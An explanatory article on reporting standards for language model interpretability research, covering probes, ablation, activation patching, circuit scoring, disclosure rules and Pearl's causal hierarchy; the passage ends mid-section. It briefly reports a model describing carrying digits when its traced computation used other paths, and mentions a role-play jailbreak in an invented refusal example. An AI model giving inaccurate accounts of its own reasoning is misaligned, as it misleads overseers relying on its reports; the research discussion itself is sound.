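# Reporting Standards for Language Model Research: Unknown Mechanisms and Claims About Reasoning

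## What papers about language models claim and how they test it

Reporting standards for language model research are the rules and habits that determine what a paper tells readers about a model, the tests behind the paper's claims, and what its authors do not know. A language model is a program that computes which word is likely to come next in a text. Its developers design a training process that sets the billions of numbers the model uses in its calculations, but they do not write the procedures it follows. They can therefore watch it answer a question correctly without knowing how it reached the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not understand how models do most of the things they do.

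Authors can easily claim more than their evidence supports. They may report that a model solves some class of problem, then add that it does so by reasoning in a particular way. The claim about reasoning needs different evidence, and most of the dispute over reporting standards is about how authors should handle such claims.

Claims about language models can concern measurements, mechanisms or explanations. A measurement is a recorded fact about a model's behaviour or internal activity, such as a test score. A mechanism is the set of interacting internal parts that produces a behaviour. An explanation is an account of why the behaviour occurs that also lets the reader predict what would happen if conditions or parts changed. In *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, Trott (2023) compares explanations to maps, arguing that a map that reproduced every point of the territory would be useless and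 that an explanation must likewise generalise beyond the cases already observed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats understanding how a network makes decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

### Four claims about one model

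In an invented example, researchers give a model 500 randomly drawn two-digit additions, and it gets 460 (92%) right. They then publish four sentences about it.

| Claim | Sentence in the invented paper | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model answers 92% of two-digit additions correctly. | Marked 500 answers |
| Failure conditions | Nearly all its errors fall on sums that need a carry, such as 17 + 25. | Sorted the 40 wrong answers by type of sum |
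| Component | Layer 12 affects the model's ability to add. | Disabled part of layer 12 and saw accuracy fall to 31% |
| Procedure | The model adds the ones digits, carries the one, then adds the tens. | Inferred it from the other results |

The score and the failure conditions describe behaviour, and anyone who can run the model can check them. The failure conditions also let readers predict that the model is more likely to get 68 + 27 wrong than 61 + 27. The component claim is about the inside of the model, and it establishes that a part matters but not what the part does, just as removing a calculator's battery stops it adding but doesn't show that the battery does arithmetic.

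Nobody in the hypothetical study tested whether the model follows the steps of the claimed procedure. A model that carried digits imperfectly would make most of its errors on sums that require carrying, but so would a model that had memorised many sums and seen fewer that require carrying.

### From text to activations to output

Before a language model processes the prompt "17+25=", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1 represents a multi-digit number as a single token, while Gemma-2 uses a separate token for each digit, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models.

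The model then replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer consists mainly of attention heads and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. The attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the position where the answer must appear can receive information about both 17 and 25. The MLP transforms the list at each position. Training sets the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The numbers the network computes while processing a particular prompt are called activations, and they change with the input.

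After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. In Trott's example, a sentence about coffee with cream is missing a word, and a model may give "sugar" a higher probability than "salt", and "soap" the lowest of the three. For the sum, "42" should have the highest probability. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again if the text needs to continue.

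Anyone with a language model's files can read every weight and activation. As Trott points out, these numbers determine how the model responds to one input but don't show how it handles a whole class of inputs. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain this by identifying which internal computations produce the model's behaviour.

### Four methods for looking inside

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. In the invented study, they would run the model on several thousand sums, save the activations at layer 12, and label each sum "carry" or "no carry". They would train the probe on some of these examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. In an early example that Trott describes, Tenney and others probed the language model BERT in 2019. They could recover a word's part of speech from early layers, while working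 out what a pronoun refers to relied more on later layers. High probe accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but the model may not use it, which is why Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

**Ablation** means removing or neutralising a component. Researchers set its activations to zero, or to their average over many prompts, then run the model again and record how much the output changes. The fall to 31% in the invented study is an ablation result.

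In **activation patching**, researchers overwrite some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observe the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for people outside the field, breaks it into three runs. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and then "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it reads the Colosseum sentence again, but with the activation at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in that context. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information is elsewhere.

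Patching can test a procedure as well as a location if the researchers state in advance what the model should output if it uses that procedure. Mueller and colleagues tested carrying in addition this way. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. The sum 30 + 47 needs no carry. If some set of activations stores the carry, then copying that set from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run should remove the carry and change nothing else, so the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The researchers counted how often the model's output matched such predictions, using only sums that it normally answered correctly.

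The results were weak. With the best of five ways of selecting activations, at the best layer, Llama-3.1 8B matched the prediction 65% of the time, and Gemma-2 stayed at chance. The same Llama model had answered 96% of additions correctly. Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models may contain no carry variable, or may store it in a form that their methods could not pick out. This matters for the invented paper because a model can score above 92% even when tests find only faint evidence that it carries digits, the procedure most people would expect. Authors also need to report their choices when patching, because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the metric or the method could lead to different interpretations.

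Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a **sparse autoencoder**, a second, small network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, then rebuilds the original activations from those features. They record which inputs activate each feature and how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. A feature that activates mainly for sums ending in 2 might be part of the model's mechanism for addition, but its label is a guess until researchers change the feature and see the model's answers change.

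### Circuits and how researchers score them

With these tools researchers assemble a circuit, a set of internal components that they propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. They usually measure how much each component, or each connection between components, affects the task, and keep those with the largest effects. To check the result, they neutralise everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. The measure that Mueller and colleagues use is

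f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of behaviour on the task, C is the circuit alone, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. In their benchmark m is the gap between the model's internal scores for two competing answers. If that gap is 6 for the whole model, 1 with everything ablated and 5 for the circuit alone, then f is (5 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.8.

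Papers commonly call this ratio "faithfulness". It is a validation metric, a score for how well a proposed explanation fits the model. In the broader sense, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation, or a model's written reasoning, reflects the process that produced the output. A circuit can reproduce 80% of the behaviour even if the researchers who found it are wrong about what each part does.

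Identifying the components of a circuit is a separate task from working out what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) starts from a known circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Earlier research had shown that the circuit was sufficient for the task but had not described the role of each component, so the researchers wrote reference descriptions for ten components by hand. They kept four that looked informative but made no causal difference, to test whether an automated explainer would be misled.

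### The four claims in a study of real addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) make and test all four kinds of claim about Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. For offsets of at most one full cycle, it answered 82% of month questions correctly, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. Most errors were on questions that run past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. They identified the MLP at layer 18 as the component involved, and within it 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons.

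Feucht and colleagues found that when the model is asked which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. This surprised them because earlier research had found that the model arranges the months in a circle in its activations, which suggested that it answers by moving around that circle. When they patched activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they patched activations from "six months after August" into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting those where it gave 114 in place of 14, and it never answered with a month.

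The researchers then used probes to study how the network represents the sum, and recovered it as a set of positions on circles, like the hands of a clock. A position that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, one that repeats every 2 separates odd from even, and those with periods of 20, 50 and 100 narrow down the size. Changing these positions to match a different sum moved the model's answer in the predicted direction, but only when the researchers made the change ten times larger. They take this as a sign that changing the positions alone may not fully override later computation. The evidence is strong that the model adds first and converts afterwards, but somewhat weaker that these positions fully account for the addition.

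*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the singular in "the addition mechanism" because the model reaches an answer only by combining several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own.

### Written reasoning as output and as evidence

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For an addition problem, these might read "7 plus 5 is 12, write 2, carry the 1". The model produces these steps as it produces any other text, by turning tokens into activations and activations into probabilities. The steps therefore need explaining too, and should not be assumed to show the procedure the model used.

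A model's written reasoning may be evidence of how it reached its answer. Once the model has written "carry the 1", those words become part of the input for everything that follows, so they can help produce the answer. Researchers can alter them to see whether the answer changes. How often written reasoning matches the underlying process varies with the task and has to be measured.

A model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that determined its last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the 1. This description is a self-report rather than a chain of thought because it came after the answer, but both are text that the model generated and have the same standing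 as evidence. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do them separately. The company also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, so it could in principle have missed some carrying.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The 92% score in the invented example raises three separate doubts, the simplest of which is sampling error. The researchers drew 500 sums, and another 500 would have given a slightly different score. The usual formula for the standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, gives about 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 89.6% to 94.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate this kind of precision for model tests. An error bar covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation, so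 the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks authors to state which sources theirs captures.

The researchers could remove the sampling error by testing all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. The score for that wording of the question would then be exact, but they would know no more than before about what the test measures or how the model adds.

A test score may reflect something other than the ability the test is named for. A model might have memorised common sums, or it might answer "17+25=" correctly but fail on "What is the sum of 17 and 25?". Mueller and colleagues guard against the effect of wording by asking each sum in six ways. Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. When Feucht and colleagues looked at questions about months that Llama had answered incorrectly, patching revealed the correct sum inside the model in 63% of their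 interventions. Treating those errors as failures of addition would often have been a mistake, since the model had added correctly and then failed to turn the number into a month.

It is also unclear which mechanism a model uses to add. Besides carrying and Anthropic's two parallel paths, researchers have proposed at least two other procedures. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and proposed that they represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it, using what the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics" in which individual neurons apply narrow rules. For example, one neuron in its tables favours the answers 250 to 259 and fits a rule for results between 240 and 270. These accounts come from different models and may partly overlap, so they need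 not all conflict. A model that added in any of these ways could score 92% on the invented test, with the same error bar.

### Four positions on what papers owe their readers

Researchers and reviewers disagree about what standards papers should meet when a model's mechanism is unknown. Some want authors to state their assumptions and say plainly what they do not know about the mechanism. Others are stricter and think authors should claim only as much about a mechanism as their causal experiments support, however many caveats they add. A third group would judge a paper by the quality of its measurements and by whether its findings help people predict or control models, even if the mechanism stays unknown. A fourth would rely on checking the work itself, using the code, data and records needed to rerun the study.

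## The case for requiring papers to state assumptions and unknowns

One reason to require authors to state their assumptions and unknowns is that readers find it hard to tell untested explanations from tested ones in print. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised four habits in machine learning papers, the first of which was failing to distinguish explanation from speculation. They thought speculation was useful because it lets authors share untested intuitions. But they objected that authors often present it as explanation, and readers then believe it because it appears in a scientific paper by presumed experts.

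Lipton and Steinhardt included their own work in the criticism. Steinhardt had once written that data with many dimensions gives an attacker more room to construct attacks, but had not run an experiment on the effect of the number of dimensions. Looking back, the two wrote that such intuitions mattered to their work and that they had been reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative. Any disclosure rule has to overcome that reluctance, because authors are often least willing to mark a claim as untested when their argument depends on it.

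### Batch normalisation and "internal covariate shift"

Their main example was the standard explanation of batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks. This example concerns how networks learn, and the experiments below mostly used image classifiers, but the same reporting problem arises when authors explain how a language model adds numbers.

During training, a network adjusts its weights after each mini-batch, a small group of examples. Batch normalisation takes each activation, computes its mean and variance over the mini-batch, and rescales it:

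y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the activation for one example, μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the mini-batch, ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable, and γ and β are numbers the network learns. If an activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 across four examples, its mean is 5 and its variance is 5, so the rescaled values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before the network applies γ and β.

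Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reported large gains from this step. An image classifier reached the same accuracy as before in one-fourteenth of the training steps, and a group of such networks beat the best published result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. They attributed the gains to reducing what they called "internal covariate shift". When earlier layers change during training, the inputs to later layers change too, and the later layers have to keep readjusting. The abstract states as fact that this shift slows training and that the method addresses it. In the body of the paper they were more careful, writing that they "expect" stable inputs to speed up training and that the method "takes a step towards" reducing the shift.

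Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the explanation was too vague to be true or false, because Ioffe and Szegedy never said by what measure the inputs change less. Other researchers repeated the explanation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with having "identified an important problem" and proposes another technique to solve it. Lipton and Steinhardt quote another paper that called it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to optimise. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) still called the explanation "the most widespread idea" about why the technique works.

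In the same year, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained one image classifier without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after every normalisation step. The mean and spread of the noise changed at each training step, so the later layers received the unstable inputs that batch normalisation was meant to prevent. The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation. It also trained much better than the network without normalisation, although its layer inputs were less stable. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

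Santurkar and colleagues then supplied the missing measure. A layer's gradient specifies how the training program should change that layer's weights. They computed the gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers, and defined the shift as the distance between the two results, ‖G − G′‖. On the original account, batch normalisation should have reduced this distance, but it often increased it. In one 25-layer network, the shift was almost zero throughout training without batch normalisation. With it, the two gradients were almost uncorrelated, yet the network learned far better. A defender of the original account could answer that Ioffe and Szegedy had some other kind of shift in mind, and no experiment can rule that out because they never said which kind they meant.

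The replacement explanation has had a similar history. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss, a measure of the network's error, vary more smoothly as the weights change, so that training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and a proof that holds under stated conditions. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) revisits the measurements and reports no evidence that the technique improves smoothness along the path that training takes. That result covers training on the whole dataset at each step, whereas most networks train on mini-batches, so it leaves the matter open. Yet *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work as having "demonstrated" that batch normalisation limits how steeply the loss can change, "thereby facilitating optimization".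 The 2021 result concerns a different property, how quickly the gradient changes, so the two do not flatly contradict each other, but it is disputed whether limiting the steepness is what makes optimization easier. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) cites another possible explanation, that batch normalisation stops a few activations in the deeper layers from growing uncontrollably large.

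The first explanation still appears in textbooks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces batch normalisation as a way "to resolve the problem of internal covariate shift", with a footnote on the sentence. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that the explanation seems not to be valid, but adds that it deserves no more criticism than the thousands of similarly vague claims that researchers publish every year. That is fair to Ioffe and Szegedy, because their technique works whatever the reason, and they may never have tried it without their intuition. But if vague explanations are that common, the case for a general rule is stronger, because correcting them one at a time takes years, while writing "we conjecture" in an abstract takes almost no effort.

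### Lin and Liu's disclosure rule

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose such a rule for papers that look inside models. Authors who make a causal claim would have to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy, which is the type of experiment and reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Activation patching is one example.
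3. List the identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support the claim, and give reasons for believing each.
4. Test or stress at least one core assumption.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Their detailed protocol is stricter on the fourth point than this summary. Authors must test each core assumption, show how the conclusion would change if the assumption were false, or say what finding would count against it. The last option takes one sentence, so authors can comply without running more experiments.

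The rule applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary, and researchers who regard their work as engineering can describe their results in other terms. But Lin and Liu count words such as "circuit" and "mediator" as causal, so leaving out the verb "cause" is not enough to avoid the rule. None of the papers they audited had a dedicated section on identification assumptions.

Lin and Liu sum up their argument as "validation is not identification". A validation metric, such as a circuit's score of 0.8, measures only fit. Identification means explaining why that result should single out the proposed mechanism over others. They cite a 2024 study by Makelov and others, who patched the direction in a model's activations that appeared to carry a known piece of information and saw the output change as expected. The output changed in the same way when they activated a perpendicular direction in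 the same small region of activation space. A researcher who had tried only the first direction would have reported a success, with no sign that anything was wrong.

The rule comes from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates causes and effects from data. Economists who claim that a training course raised wages are expected to state their assumptions that one person's attendance did not affect another person's wages, and that attendees and non-attendees were otherwise comparable after accounting for the characteristics recorded in the data. Other economists can then challenge either assumption. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this practice did not end disputes in econometrics, and they ask interpretability researchers only to write down their assumptions, not to adopt the field's statistical methods.

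The comparison with economics is imperfect because economists often have only records of what people did, while interpretability researchers can change any activation and run the model again. But interpretability researchers still need assumptions, since each item on Lin and Liu's lists can go wrong even when researchers control the experiment completely. The table applies their lists for patching and sparse autoencoders to the invented study of addition.

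| Method | Assumption | What it would mean for addition |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Circuit completeness: the chosen components account for every causal pathway | No other part of the model contributes to the sum |
| Patching | Pathway exclusivity: patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits | The new answer comes from the patched part, not from a backup that the patch switched on |
| Patching | Metric sufficiency: the score reflects the property of interest | A fall in accuracy means worse adding, not trouble writing numbers |
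| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary basis recoverability: the features are the model's own units, not one of many possible ways to divide up its activations | The model itself uses a unit for "sum ends in 2" |
| Sparse autoencoder | Feature atomicity: no feature splits into simpler ones | That unit is not a bundle of separate units for 12, 22, 32 and so on |
| Sparse autoencoder | Monosemanticity: each feature stands for one coherent concept | It does not also respond to, say, dates |
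| Sparse autoencoder | Feature completeness: the features include everything causally relevant | No step of the addition is missing from them |

Few claims need the whole list. "Layer 12 affects the model's ability to add" requires little beyond metric sufficiency, but "the circuit in layer 12 performs the addition" also requires completeness and exclusivity. Writing out the list shows an author how much stronger the second claim is.

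Later work has challenged some of these assumptions. Lin and Liu describe experiments by Leask and others, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were absent from a smaller one. Lin and Liu conclude that dictionary basis recoverability fails. The missing features are more direct evidence that the smaller autoencoder was incomplete, and they less clearly rule out a single correct set of units. Readers can debate which assumption the evidence undermines only because someone has distinguished the two.

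### Mechanism cards and multiplicity statements

McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, makes a related proposal for scientists who use machine learning, especially language models, to find mechanisms in data about the world, and for any workflow that presents its output as mechanistic. The paper is not about research on the insides of language models. McCormick worries that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations, and that a language model will turn them into one fluent story.

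Under the proposal, every mechanistic explanation would come with a mechanism card, a short appendix in which authors state what they assume about the mechanism, what they assume about how their measurements relate to it, and which parts of the mechanism those assumptions settle. They would also have to name a falsifier, which is a test or new measurement that would rule out the proposed mechanism. Where the evidence fits more than one mechanism, authors would add a multiplicity statement that lists those mechanisms and marks the conclusions that hold under all of them.

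McCormick illustrates the problem with a simulation of Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed plants from the first hybrid generation, the offspring fell into four types in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. His rules of inheritance predict this ratio, but so does a rival account in which two weighted coins decide shape and colour, each giving the dominant trait three times out of four. More plants from the same cross would not distinguish the two accounts, but other kinds of cross would. In a multiplicity statement about the original counts, a researcher would give both accounts, note that they predict the same ratio for the next batch from the same cross, and name a different cross that could falsify one of them.

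The authors of the invented paper on addition could do the same for carrying and memorisation, which both fit their results.

### Papers that admit ignorance

Some published papers already meet part of this requirement. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for confining a long speculative comparison with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". They also commend a set of practical guidelines for training networks whose author told readers that the recommendations "should be challenged" and often lacked formal validation.

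*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) is blunter about not knowing why its method works. The paper tests a language model whose MLP block is changed to compute two lists of numbers from its input and multiply them entry by entry, so that one list acts as a gate on the other. Shazeer kept the number of parameters and the amount of computation equal. Log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, fell from 1.677 with the ordinary block to 1.633 with the best gated one. In shorter training runs the gap was 0.055, about ten times the typical spread between repeated runs. The conclusion offers "no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work" and attributes their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

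That is clearly not a tested explanation, but it still discloses little. Shazeer's own results narrow the possible explanations, and the paper doesn't mention this. A gated block with no nonlinear function improved the score to 1.648, while changing the nonlinear function without adding a gate made the score very slightly worse. The multiplication therefore looks more important than the choice of function, and a sentence saying so would have given readers a place to start looking for the mechanism.

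Others have since tried to explain why gating helps. Queiruga, in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, argues that the multiplication gives the network a squared term, and that on function-reconstruction tasks this makes error fall with the cube of the number of parameters instead of the square. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) examines how gating affects training, and describes the theoretical reasons for the gains as still "poorly understood". The question was therefore still open six years after Shazeer's admission, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had tested the covariate-shift account within three years of its publication. Two cases cannot show whether a bold explanation attracts tests faster than an admitted gap, especially since batch normalisation was already in use almost everywhere by 2018. But they do count against assuming that admitting a mechanism is unknown will by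 itself bring quick answers.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) disclose more in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, diagrams that partly trace the intermediate steps between one prompt and the model's response. They write that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", that the published examples are successes, and that these are "undoubtedly a biased sample". A reader who knows this will not take a dozen clear diagrams as evidence that most of the model's behaviour is this easy to trace. The estimate of a quarter is rough, since Lindsey and colleagues do not define "satisfying" and say the rate is hard to quantify.

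The most useful admissions in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concern particular results. The paper reports signs that the model had picked a rhyme word before starting a line of poetry, but only in about half of the poems investigated. It says the tool may have missed the relevant features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan ahead. The paper also warns that some of its checks were bound to succeed, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer and certain direct effects before that layer must therefore agree with the graph. For this reason, it gives more weight to changes in the model's output.

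### A disclosure for the addition study

An empty disclosure for the invented paper might read:

> Our understanding of how the model adds is incomplete, and more work is needed.

This would be true of any paper on any model, so it gives readers no information about this one. A useful version needs one more experiment, with a result as invented as the rest:

> Our only causal claim is that part of layer 12 contributes to the model's accuracy on two-digit addition. Ablating that part cut accuracy from 92% to 31%. We assume that the ablation harmed addition in particular rather than the model's handling of numbers in general. To test this, we asked the ablated model to copy 500 two-digit numbers, and it copied 96% of them correctly. A much lower score would have counted against this assumption. We also assume that the ablation did not push later layers into a state they never normally reach,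 but we have not tested this. If it did, layer 12 may matter much less than the fall to 31% suggests. We do not know what procedure the model follows. Most errors involve a carry, which fits both a model that carries unreliably and a model that memorised many sums, few of them with carries. We could test this by copying activations from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, but we have not done so. An answer of 32 would favour carrying. Any other answer would tell us little, because we might have copied the wrong activations.

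The hypothetical authors have now withdrawn their claim about the model's procedure. Their remaining claim is narrower, and a sceptical reader knows which experiment to run next.

### Boilerplate, narrative and unnoticed unknowns

If journals and conferences require a section on assumptions and unknowns, authors may fill it with stock phrases. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want guidance that helps reviewers tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. They also supply templates for each method, but these could make the problem worse because authors can copy them straight into a methods section. Reviewers could quickly check for boilerplate by asking whether the section would fit another paper unchanged. There is evidence on how well reporting checklists have worked elsewhere, but Lin and Liu's argument does not settle that question.

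Authors also have reasons to say little. In *Show me science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica observes that tight page limits and the wish to avoid giving reviewers "more to pick apart" encourage authors to bury details. Jessica asks them instead to show the prompts they used, raw model outputs, cases where the system failed, and how they chose the study's design and sample size. Such material is harder to fake with a stock phrase than a statement of assumptions, but it cannot replace that statement. For example, a reader could not learn from forty wrong sums in an appendix that the authors never tested for carrying.

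Another objection is that papers need a clear narrative. Most readers remember a few sentences at best, so a good author picks one to three claims, arranges the evidence around them and cuts the rest. Seven numbered assumptions in the middle would distract readers from the findings. This objection has some merit, and authors who follow Lin and Liu's protocol exactly will lose space they could have used for results.

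The batch normalisation case suggests that disclosure matters most when a paper has a strong narrative. "Internal covariate shift" was a memorable name for a simple story, which spread without the hedges in the body of the paper. Lin and Liu demand that authors use the abstract, the part most people read, to state what kind of claim they are making. Such disclosures can be short. "Disabling part of layer 12 cuts accuracy to 31%; we did not test how the model adds" is a clear story, and shorter than the original. Authors can put the complete list of assumptions in an appendix if they keep the one most likely to fail in the main text. They also know the weak points of their work better than any reader does, and if they leave them out to keep the story clean, readers will misjudge how much to trust the work.

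The hardest objection to answer is that authors cannot list unknowns they have not noticed. Lists of the known assumptions and unknowns for each method help a little. Lin and Liu note that a well-known 2023 paper on a circuit in the language model GPT-2 did not state that patching might activate parallel circuits, and that Makelov and others raised this kind of concern a year later. An author using such a list today would see the concern before publishing. But these lists are based on failures that someone has already diagnosed, so they offer less protection against new ones.

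In 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy could have named a result that would disprove their explanation, even though they could not have been expected to list a smoother loss or runaway activations as rival explanations. If training is fast because inputs are stable, then a network with deliberately unstable inputs should train slowly. They could have written that prediction without knowing the true explanation, and Santurkar and colleagues tested it three years later.

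## The case for limiting claims to what the causal evidence supports

A paper can disclose every assumption behind a claim and still claim too much. Suppose the invented addition study reports that layer 12 performs the addition, then adds that nobody checked whether other layers contribute. A careful reader can correct for this, but someone who reads only the abstract will believe something that nobody tested. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing the claim itself. By that standard, the study should report only that layer 12 affects accuracy, which is all the ablation showed, until another experiment supports a stronger claim.

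Under this standard, hedging makes little difference to how a claim is judged. The codebook for their survey of 186 claims puts "may encode" at the same level as "encodes" because a hurried reader could take the same message from both.

### Estimands and what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues want authors to begin with the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the research question. "By how much does the refusal rate change when we replace these activations with their average?" has an estimand. "Is this the refusal layer?" doesn't, because it is unclear what number would answer it. The first question also specifies an intervention class, meaning the kinds of change to the model that the claim covers. Replacing activations with zero, for example, is a different intervention from replacing them with an average. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two as different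 doses on a single scale.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up give the same results for both, so "the left one is magnetised" and "the right one is magnetised" belong to the same equivalence class until someone tests the filings with a magnet.

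An estimand is identifiable if all hypotheses in the same equivalence class give it the same value and hypotheses in different classes give it different values. Estimating it then tells researchers which class contains the true hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is true. For example, without a magnet, researchers can determine the weight of the filings but not which one is magnetised.

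Authors can therefore overclaim by using the wrong type of evidence for the question, or by using the right type but overlooking other answers that fit the evidence equally well.

### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues sort types of evidence using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the formulas below, y is 1 if a model refuses a request and 0 if it complies, h is a set of the model's activations, h′ is the set of values researchers replace them with, and x₀ is one particular prompt.

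| Level | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | p(y ∣ h) ≠ p(y) |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | p(y ∣ do(h := h′)) ≠ p(y) |
| Counterfactual | For this prompt, would changing the activations have changed the answer? | y_{h←h′}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀) |

The expression p(y ∣ h = h′) gives the refusal rate among prompts that produce the activations h′, while p(y ∣ do(h = h′)) gives the refusal rate when researchers set the activations to h′ regardless of the prompt.

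Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the level above it. According to *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), each level requires strictly more detailed causal knowledge than the one below it.

### A refusal example in numbers

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with the refusal of harmful requests. All the numbers here are invented.

Researchers give a model 1,000 harmful requests, and it refuses 500. They train a probe on the activations of 50 neurons in layer 15 and test it on new requests. When the probe predicts refusal, the model refuses 92% of the time, against 50% overall. This result supports the claim that refusal is decodable from these neurons, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the neurons compute it. An earlier layer might respond to any mention of weapons, and that response might both affect the 50 neurons and trigger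 refusal through a path that bypasses them.

The researchers then average the neurons' activations over the refused requests and set the neurons to this average, h′, while the model processes another 1,000 requests. The refusal rate rises from 50% to 80%. If the neurons had no influence, it would have stayed at 50%. The researchers may now write "Setting these neurons to h′ raises refusal on the prompts we tested." They may not write "These neurons are the refusal mechanism", since other parts of the model could also produce refusals. They also may not promise that the edit will stop new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to bypass a model's refusals.

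The rise to 80% also does not determine how the edit affects any single request. The edit may turn 300 compliant answers into refusals and leave the rest unchanged, or it may turn all 500 compliant answers into refusals and 200 refusals into compliant answers, which gives the same total. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) sorts causal questions by whether answering them requires the separate distributions of outcomes, their joint distribution, or information about one individual.

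Finally, the researchers pick one jailbreak, a harmful request disguised as a scene in a play, with which the model complied. They ask whether setting the neurons to h′ would have made it refuse. Pearl's recipe for such questions has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer from what happened everything else that determined this answer, including any randomness in the choice of words.
2. Action: set the neurons to h′.
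3. Prediction: run the model forward with everything from the abduction step held fixed.

If the model now refuses, the researchers may write "On this run, setting these neurons to h′ would have caused refusal." They may not write "The edit works against jailbreaks that use role-play", because that claim includes prompts they have not tried.

### Patching, backups and necessity

Joshi and colleagues also work through some common results that authors overstate. Activation patching shows that changing a set of components, S, changes the output on average over prompts:

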